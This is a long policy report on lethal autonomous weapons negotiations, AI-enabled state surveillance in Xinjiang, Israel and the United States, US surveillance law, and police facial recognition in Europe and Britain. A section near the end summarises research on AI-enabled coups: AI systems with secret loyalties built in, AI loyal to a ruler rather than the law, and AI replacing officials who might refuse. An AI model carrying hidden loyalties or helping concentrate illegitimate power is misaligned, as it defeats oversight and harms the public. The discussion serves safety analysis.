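| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
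| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The protocol had clear majority support at the start of the week, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday its opponents had put the important words in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework. The treaty's supporters then gave up their demand for a binding instrument to keep the word "negotiate" in the text. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and the conference ended shortly before five in the morning without a commitment to negotiate.

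The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, at Russia's own suggestion, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. But that committee was told to produce a convention and could vote if consensus failed. The new CCW mandate specifies no legal form, and any party can block the result. The 2021 Review Conference also used the word "elaborate", and no treaty followed.

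Løvold attributes the blocked agenda and the final refusals to Russia, but writes that both Russia and the United States gradually weakened the text and got the outcome they wanted. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian were less critical of the United States, saying that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the American delegation had looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts of the week can be right, because a delegation can help find a compromise while making sure that it isn't binding.

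The United States had asked for five years, but supporters of a treaty won an earlier deadline of 2028. Thöni called the result a significant success, citing the two-year limit in particular. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that people could focus on its shortcomings. Governments will decide in 2028 whether to make the instrument binding.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

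Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during the same week. According to Antena 3, American diplomats told the Geneva conference that the two presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control".

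US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). In an earlier agreement that was narrower but firmer, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

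Even if put in writing, Bessent's version would commit the two armies to very little. The officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name was "involved" in the decision, and so was whoever loaded a list of target types into a drone before launch. Both presidents' endorsement of human control may still be useful, because their diplomats can cite it when the Geneva talks resume. But neither government has changed its position on a treaty.

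### The routes that remain

The CCW's main advantage is that its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a rule they all accepted would apply to most of the world's major armies. Singapore's delegation argued in September that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. The experts could also use the next two years to restore some of what they removed. But Russia can block the final text in 2028, as it blocked the verb in 2026.

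Article 8 of the convention offers one way around a veto on starting negotiations. A majority of the parties, currently 65, can trigger a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and all states may attend (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Panama raised this option in September. The 70 parties already in favour of negotiations seem to be enough, if all of them would take that step against Russian and American wishes. However, Article 8 doesn't specify how such a conference would vote, and Russia would surely demand consensus again.

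No state has a veto in the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus, and a few days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise take the experts' elements to the General Assembly, put back the missing provisions and call a vote. But the vote wouldn't make any state join the treaty. Russia never joined the Arms Trade Treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

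Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN. After the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2006, Norway invited interested governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a ban in May 2008. According to RBC-Ukraine, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch mentioned a similar period, 15 months, when she rejected the five years the United States had requested. By the end of 2023, the treaty's members had destroyed all their declared cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined. Russia and Ukraine have used these weapons in their current war, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023.

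A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than the ban on cluster bombs. Inspectors can count cluster bombs, but a drone that waits for its operator's choice may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. To check compliance, members would have to show one another their testing records or code, which armed forces have been very reluctant to do.

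An independent treaty would probably also attract fewer states than the vote in New York suggests. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the CCW. South Korea also warned against dividing the effort, and Germany called the CCW "the right place". Any new forum could still leave out systems like Maven and Lavender if it started from the experts' definition. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect these talks with the broader discussion of military AI.

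States that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons would accept limits on their own forces while Russia accepted none. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they want to be able to use them against a Russian invasion. Governments with the same fear may be reluctant to give up drones that keep working when jammed.

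## State surveillance platforms in Xinjiang, Israel and the United States

The Geneva talks are about weapons in armed conflict, so no agreement there would restrict what a government's police, spies or immigration officers do with AI. Many of them use surveillance platforms, which combine records from many sources, link them to individual people and flag some of those people to officials. The usual result is a visit, an arrest or a deportation, although intelligence officers say they have also used such records to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

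### From scattered records to one file

Suppose a nurse drives to another city for a funeral. Her phone company records which masts her phone used, a roadside camera reads her number plate, a petrol station logs her bank card, and a cousin tags her in a photograph. Each record alone shows very little about her trip.

Joining records is easy when they share an identifier. In a country that ties SIM cards, cars and bank accounts to a national identity number, one query can retrieve all of a person's records. Elsewhere the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person, by comparing names, birth dates and addresses or by detecting that two devices are in the same house every night. It sometimes makes a wrong match and adds a stranger's journeys to the nurse's file, where they look just like her own.

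The platform then applies a rule or a score. A rule might alert police whenever someone on a list leaves the district, while a score adds up many weaker signals, as Lavender reportedly does for residents of Gaza. An official gets the name, perhaps with an instruction to question the person. The official usually enters the result, which adds to the person's file even if a visit turns up nothing.

When police use software to look for a rare behaviour, most of the people it flags will be innocent. Imagine a city of 1 million in which 100 people are planning an attack. Software that flags 90 per cent of the plotters and only 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 10,089 people, of whom 90 are plotters. The list might still be useful to police who check each name carefully, but detaining everyone on it would mean locking up 9,999 innocent people.

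Computers have linked records for decades, but until recently they handled speech and casual writing poorly, so interpreters and analysts had to choose a few people to listen to. Now speech recognition can transcribe calls, translation software can translate the transcripts into the officer's language, and a language model can search them by meaning and summarise the results. An officer could ask who has been talking about a demonstration and get a paragraph on each person.

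The software also makes mistakes that an interpreter wouldn't. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook had automatically translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

### Xinjiang's policing platform

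Chinese authorities run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. A Human Rights Watch researcher called it the "system of systems" in BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's mobile app in early 2018 and reverse-engineered it with help from Cure53, a Berlin security firm. Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

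The app gave officials forms for recording details such as a person's blood type, the colour of their car and how they practised their religion. It also assigned officials investigations. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, for example, an official had to ask why and choose from a list of reasons, such as renovation or new appliances. The official could then mark the case for further investigation. Using a phone registered to somebody else also triggered an investigation. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who rarely socialised with neighbours or avoided the front door. It also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

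None of this needs very advanced AI, because detecting that a phone's user isn't its registered owner only requires comparing two records. The platform's power came mainly from the amount of data and from what police did with the names. Human Rights Watch found that officials sent some of the people the platform flagged to political education camps.

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin covering one week in June 2017. The platform had flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. One woman had been flagged because of four phone calls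 from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's.

China's embassy in London called the documents published in 2019 fabrications. Chinese officials described the camps as vocational training centres that kept people away from extremism, and said Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack. Xinjiang did suffer deadly attacks before 2017, but their absence afterwards doesn't show that detaining people for calls from relatives helped prevent them. The Aksu list also undermines the claim that the platform picked out dangerous people precisely. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's arbitrary detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denied.

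The evidence from the app, the bulletin and the list is consistent, but nearly all of it dates from 2016 to 2019, so it is much less informative about how the platform works today. Human Rights Watch thought that many of the practices, perhaps all, broke Chinese law. Even so, the law was little help to the woman in Aksu, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, which ordered the campaign.

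### The Israeli archive of Palestinian phone calls

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, used to store the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate area inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit could then store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

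Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". The documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but this includes data from other military units. Sources put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, according to a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. At the same rate, that would be about 140 million hours of audio, which 70,000 people working full-time would need a year to listen to.

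The Israeli military uses software to transcribe and translate its archive of intercepted calls and messages, and cross-checks them with its own targeting systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*. Unit 8200 had also used intercepted Palestinian communications to build a tool similar to ChatGPT, according to The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025).

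Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives, and one officer said it was reassuring to know that the system would pick up a person who talked about becoming a martyr. But an officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest somebody without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Collecting everything creates this danger even when each recording is accurate, because most people have said something on the phone that would look bad in a police file.

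#### What Microsoft found and switched off

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the August investigation it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review the matter again.

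On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry. He wrote that Microsoft had not opened any of the customer's files. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements and staff emails, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A supplier can therefore learn a fair amount about misuse without reading a customer's data, but Microsoft investigated properly only after journalists had published what insiders told them.

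The Israeli military has said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working" with it on storing or processing data. That statement is hard to reconcile with Smith's message. Microsoft denied knowing that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' calls. One intelligence source doubted that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could have been unaware of this, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

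Switching off the services didn't destroy the archive. The Irish Examiner reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military commented.

The consequences inside Microsoft were more lasting. The head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the branch's dealings with the defence ministry. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported concern at headquarters that other units were breaking the terms too, and Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* adds that the company feared lawsuits and fines in Europe. The digital rights group EFF complained in May that Microsoft still hadn't said exactly which services it had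 suspended. In June, Microsoft finished the review and promised closer human rights oversight of national security customers, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026).

Other suppliers may find it harder to act. Amazon and Google won Israel's main government cloud contract in 2021, and Globes reports that people in the industry believe the contract lets the government collect data more freely and makes it difficult for either company to cancel. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for face matching. Amazon said it couldn't see what customers run, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*, although the department had reportedly told Amazon about its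 project. The investigation didn't establish that Amazon's tool was used unlawfully.

The people in these archives have little influence over any of this. Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli military law, can't vote in Israeli elections, and aren't Microsoft's customers. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry seems to have worried most about courts in Europe. It warned that human rights laws there could lead to orders restricting cloud services.

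### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) finds, detains and deports people who are in the country illegally. In April 2025 it gave Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven system, a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS. The software is meant to help ICE choose whom to pursue, follow each case through to deportation and track who leaves voluntarily. The contract runs until September 2027. In February 2026 Wired reported another agreement, under which agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, could buy up to $1 billion of Palantir's products over five years.

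Another Palantir tool, ELITE, puts possible targets on a map. The news site 404 Media obtained the tool's user guide and reported in January 2026 that an officer can open a file on each person, with a score for how likely they are to live at the address shown. Some addresses came from the health department, which runs Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. An ICE officer testified in Oregon that officers would rather go to an area with many pins on the map than to a single house with a low score. The software can therefore influence which neighbourhoods officers visit, and so whom else they stop there.

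ICE also uses Palantir software with a language model to summarise tips from the public and translate those not in English, according to the department's list of its AI systems. ICE has bought access to Webloc, a Penlink tool that uses location data from ordinary phone apps. An officer can draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it and track one to its overnight location. Some officers also have a face-matching app.

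The government has a reasonable legal case for much of this. Congress has made it ICE's job to find people who have no right to stay, and an immigration statute requires federal agencies to give immigration officials information on the identity and location of foreigners on request. In March 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data, to reduce waste and fraud. ICE's contract documents give priority to violent criminals, gang members and people who have overstayed visas. More accurate addresses could mean fewer raids on the wrong home. The department says it respects privacy and civil liberties.

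US legal limits on sharing personal records between agencies are uneven. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts this sharing, but it covers only citizens and permanent residents. Tax records have stronger protection. In November 2025, a federal judge in Washington found that the Internal Revenue Service had broken the law by giving ICE the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and stopped further transfers while the case continued. A month later, a judge in California let the Department of Health and Human Services give ICE basic details of Medicaid recipients who were in the country illegally, but not their medical records.

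ICE can arrest someone on a warrant that another immigration official has signed. No judge needs to review the address score or the records behind it, so a person the software has linked to the wrong address may be able to challenge the error only after officers have come to the door.

### What US law lets the government collect, buy and search

American surveillance law depends heavily on how an agency gets the data. An agency may need a judge's approval to get information about a person from a phone company, but may be able to buy the same information from an advertising business without that approval.

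| Data | What a federal agency generally needs |
| --- | --- |
| Private calls or messages of a person in the United States whom it is targeting | A court order based on probable cause |
| A week or more of past location data from a phone company | A warrant |
| Phone location data from a commercial broker | A contract with the seller and compliance with the agency's own policy |
| Messages of a foreigner abroad, collected through an American company under Section 702 | Yearly court approval of the procedures, with no individual order |
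| An American's side of those messages | No separate order to collect it, and usually no warrant to search it |
| Public social media posts | Usually just an authorised purpose |

The rule on phone companies comes from *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision. Agencies have argued that it doesn't apply to data that anyone can buy. The argument has some force, since it would be odd to forbid the police to buy what a hedge fund can. But police have the power to arrest people, which private buyers lack, and few people realise that a weather app may reveal to the police where they live. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought location data. In 2024 the House passed a bill to ban such purchases, but the Senate didn't pass it.

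AI may also make the most difference to how agencies use bought data. Records of a hundred million phones are of little use to an agency that has to read them by hand. In November 2026, more than two dozen advocacy groups told congressional leaders that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data at scale, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. A contract for "all lawful uses" would let an agency run a model over all the data it has bought, which is one reason Anthropic wanted a separate limit on domestic surveillance.

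#### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American phone and internet companies. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send a special court their rules for choosing targets and searching the collected communications. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the judges approve the rules but not the individual targets. Section 702 also allowed agencies to search the data to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States.

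When a target writes to an American, both sides of the conversation go into the database. The FBI may then search it for that American by name or email address. The government says it doesn't need a warrant because it collected the messages lawfully. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* recounts a case about one US resident in which a federal judge in Brooklyn disagreed but still allowed the evidence. The same newsletter cites a 2022 surveillance court opinion that reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign.

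The government says most items in the president's daily intelligence briefing include information from Section 702. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the National Security Agency, told Congress that the programme had helped disrupt terrorist attacks and find the Chinese sources of chemicals for fentanyl, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026). Critics mostly accept the programme's value against foreign targets but object to the searches for Americans. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (2026), argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections.

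Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) expired on 12 June 2026, after the House had rejected even a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved another year of it in March, which allows agencies to keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, they would generally need a separate order for each target. The rest of FISA remains in force, including its emergency powers (Homeland Security Newswire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026).

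Intelligence officials had predicted serious harm from a lapse of Section 702. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The old court approval was still in force, so this isn't a fair test of the programme's value. Clayton worried that companies might start refusing to cooperate.

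In April the House passed a renewal until 2029 that included criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules but no warrant requirement. In June the Senate refused, by 52 votes to 47, to take it up. Locke Step reports that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, has proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill, which would get it passed before Democrats take over Congress in January. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, says a renewal this year has to be part of a larger bill but hasn't said which. Banner and Backbone reports that the top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposes using the defence bill, and that Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House intelligence committee, expects the next Congress to pass a "very different" law. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House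 Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

Outside checks have weakened. The government's privacy oversight board warned in 2023 that the Section 702 programme posed significant risks to civil liberties. The board is now in limbo because of a lawsuit over Trump's dismissal of its Democratic members (Tuccille, 2026, *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*).

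### Fewer people who might refuse

Surveillance has traditionally needed a large staff. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of 16 million, and many more informers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this dependence on other people limits what rulers can do. Someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and enough of them may refuse to stop the attempt. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

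The paper is mainly about coups, and about AI that is more capable than the best human experts. It identifies three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI that is loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears neutral. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is good at planning, cyber attacks or weapons design.

The argument applies to surveillance in a milder form, since a government that already holds power may also need fewer people to watch its opponents. People in all three countries have refused to take part. In 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 publicly refused to help spy on Palestinians, saying the army used private information to pressure innocent people. The acting head of the US tax agency resigned in April 2025 after the government agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE. In Xinjiang, a county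 official named Wang Yongzhi released more than 7,000 people from the camps without permission, and the party prosecuted him for it, according to documents leaked to the New York Times.

Wang's refusal freed thousands of people, at least for a time, but Unit 8200 went on to collect far more data than it had in 2014, and the tax agency handed over its first addresses four months after the resignation. Refusal seems to be a weak check on collecting data, which takes few people, and a stronger check on detaining people.

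Leaks may matter more. The public learned about the archive on Azure because 11 insiders talked. If software does the listening, translating and sorting, fewer people will know enough to expose a similar programme. A model that summarises a million calls won't report abuse unless somebody has designed it to, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to buy one that does.

So far, though, governments have added staff along with surveillance software. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 police and security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in a single year as it built its platform. ICE said in January 2026 that it had hired over 12,000 officers and agents. The software produces more names, but officers still have to visit those people in person. AI first replaces analysts, who are few and already carefully vetted. East Germany also found plenty of willing employees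 for forty years, which gives reason to doubt how much refusal by staff ever protected people.

None of this refutes the argument, because Davidson and colleagues describe much more capable systems than these governments have used. It does suggest that the jobs involving force are worth watching. Xinjiang's app also scored the officials who used it, which suggests a ruler could get the same result without replacing the police, by monitoring every policeman's work so that refusal becomes dangerous.

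### Safeguards and what they would cost

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems not to help with coups and to write the same rule into government contracts. They also want independent experts to audit models for secret loyalties, and strong security to stop insiders from tampering with them. They say developers should disclose what their systems can do and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. They want governments to set rules for lawful use, buy military AI from more than one developer, and avoid putting any single national AI project under a few people's control.

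Some of these proposals conflict. Giving more people access to a dangerous capability makes a monopoly less likely, but it also gives thieves and terrorists more chances to get it. An audit for secret loyalties depends on the methods available for finding them, and it might miss a well-hidden one.

The rule against illegal use also does little to limit surveillance. An AI system that follows the law would refuse to help soldiers storm a parliament, but it would probably agree to map the movements of everyone at a protest using bought phone data, because American law generally allows an agency to do that. In Xinjiang, the authorities could change or ignore the law.

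A developer can set stricter limits than the law does, as Microsoft did. But it's uncomfortable to let a company decide which of an elected government's policies may go ahead, and a company could use the same power to resist a tax investigation. Trump's June memorandum forbids suppliers to disable AI systems on which US forces depend. Davidson and colleagues would answer that developers and governments should agree on the rules openly and in advance. That would be better than a dispute during an operation, but only a government that wants to be limited would agree to such rules.

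Requiring a judge's approval for certain searches would put a person who can refuse back into the process without relying on companies. The FBI reported 5,518 searches for Americans in Section 702 data in 2024, about 15 a day, down from 57,094 the year before. That seems a manageable number for a court with emergency procedures, although the usual objection is that courts would be too slow. However, a model that searches the whole database continuously would make it much harder to say what counts as one search.

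## Police facial recognition in the European Union and Britain

Facial recognition lets police look for someone in a crowd without knowing which phone they carry or which car they drive. EU law forbids police to use it live in public places except in three cases, which need permission from a court or an independent authority. Britain has no specific law on the technology, so police forces set their own rules within the general law. London's Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in a year, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

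### How live face matching works

Lawyers call this remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera with a database. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment, describe how the Met does it. The steps are roughly these:

1. Officers draw up a watchlist of people they want to find. Software turns each person's photograph into a set of numbers that describes the face.
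2. A camera films people walking past, and the software turns their faces into numbers in the same way.
3. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist and scores how similar the faces are.
4. If a score reaches a set threshold, officers get an alert. They look at the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person.
5. If no score reaches the threshold, the software deletes the passer-by's numbers immediately.

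The Met usually sets the threshold at a similarity score of 0.64, which doesn't mean a 64 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. A lower threshold would catch more wanted people whose photographs are old or blurred, but it would also flag more innocent people. The College of Policing, which writes national guidance, expects forces to keep false alerts to no more than 1 in 1,000 faces in most situations.

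### Why a low error rate can mislead

On 3 August 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition cameras for just over three hours on Cricklewood Broadway, a shopping street in north-west London. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records about 3,500 faces and a watchlist of 18,045 people, which implies some 63 million comparisons. The software gave six alerts, one of them wrong. Officers arrested two people.

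Police calculate the false-alert rate by dividing false alerts by faces scanned, which here gives 1 in 3,500, or 0.029 per cent. That sounds tiny, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know something else:

share of alerts that are false = false alerts ÷ (false alerts + true alerts)

On Cricklewood Broadway, one in six alerts was wrong. That share depends heavily on how rare the wanted people are, as in the imaginary search for 100 plotters in a city of 1 million. If only one wanted person had passed that day instead of five, the false-alert rate would have been the same, but half the alerts would have been wrong.

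| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of alerts | Arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met, Cricklewood Broadway, 3 August 2026 | 3,500 | 6 | 1 | 0.029% | 17% | 2 |
| Met, Brixton Road, 17 July 2026 | 28,555 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 962 |
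| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% | 0 |

The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, had a slightly lower false-alert rate than the Met, but their only alert was wrong. Perhaps few wanted people passed through the stations, or perhaps the software missed them. The figures don't show which, because nobody can count the wanted people a camera fails to recognise.

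The guidance also allows far more errors than the Met makes. At the permitted rate of 1 false alert per 1,000 faces, scanning 4.2 million faces would produce 4,200 false alerts, compared with about 14 at the Met's rate in the year to September 2025. The software used to be much worse, with false alerts outnumbering true ones every year from 2017 to 2020, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*.

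### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places since February 2025. The three exceptions allow it where strictly necessary for:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
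- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the country punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These three exceptions apply only in countries that pass their own laws to allow them, and a country can allow all, some or none. Police there must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision binds them.

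Suppose a man abducts a girl in a country that has passed such a law, and detectives think he will take her through the main railway station. Because this is an emergency, the Act would let police start face matching there without permission, but they would have to apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge refused, they would have to stop immediately and delete everything they had collected. Even with permission, they could look only for the girl and her abductor, so they couldn't add 18,000 other names to the watchlist.

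Most of the Met's use of facial recognition would therefore be illegal in the EU. A French or German force couldn't scan a shopping street for people who had missed a court date for shoplifting, however accurate its software was. Denmark isn't bound by the ban and Ireland is partly exempt, because both have opt-outs from EU policing and justice rules.

#### Who has to check a match

The Act bars police from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the output of a real-time system. This rules out an automatic arrest warrant. But an officer who glances at two photographs before making an arrest could argue that the decision wasn't based solely on the software, even if automation bias made the glance worthless as a check.

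The Act sets a stricter rule for remote identification systems that it classes as high-risk. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do the most damage.

The two-person rule isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until August 2028, but that later date doesn't affect face matching. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The ban on live use has not been delayed.

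#### Recorded footage and national security

The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. The Act treats these as high-risk and will usually require police to seek authorisation within 48 hours, but that duty has been postponed as well. Police can't avoid the ban by briefly delaying a search, because short delays still count as real time, but the Act doesn't specify how long a delay must be before the ban no longer applies.

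In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted LGBT events and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Whether they were right depends partly on how soon police search the pictures, although people may be just as afraid to join a march if they could be identified a month later.

The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. In the earlier hypothetical case, a minister secretly put forty journalists on a railway station's watchlist. This would break the ban if police ran the cameras to enforce the law. The minister might avoid the ban by giving the cameras to an intelligence service and calling the journalists a threat to national security. If police then used the same system to look for burglars, the Act would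 apply again. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such blanket exemption.

### How British police came to write their own rules

British police use facial recognition under their general common law powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law. The government has called this a "patchwork" that gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence, according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*.

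In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in *Bridges* because the force hadn't set clear criteria for who could go on a facial recognition watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. The judges didn't forbid the technology, so other forces could continue using it if they wrote better policies.

The second big case began near London Bridge in February 2024, when the Met's software matched Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. The Met later paid him a settlement and rewrote its policy. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new policy.

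The claimants lost in April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists three situations in which the new policy allows live facial recognition: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. The judges found that these limits, together with rules on watchlists and approval by senior officers, were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

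The ruling in the Met's favour was limited in scope because Thompson and Carlo didn't argue that scanning so many people was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under equality law. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. In September, Big Brother Watch was backing an attempt to appeal, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

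The Met's records also suggest that the limits are looser in practice than on paper. Between January and mid-October 2026 the force logged nearly 300 deployments, all for crime hotspots or events. None was based on intelligence that a particular person would be there, the ground for deployment closest to what EU law requires.

### The police case

The strongest argument for the cameras is that they find people police have failed to find by other means. Jacques (2025) reports in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* that they led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, including 549 of people wanted by the courts. One man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival in west London, had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. The cameras contributed to 121 of the 636 arrests at the 2026 festival, about twice as many as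 they had the year before.

Officers also use the cameras to check people under court restrictions. In July 2025 they stopped a registered sex offender in Lewisham and found that he was using an app to hide his browsing history, in breach of a court order. He went to prison. Such checks partly explain why fewer than half of the Met's alerts end in an arrest.

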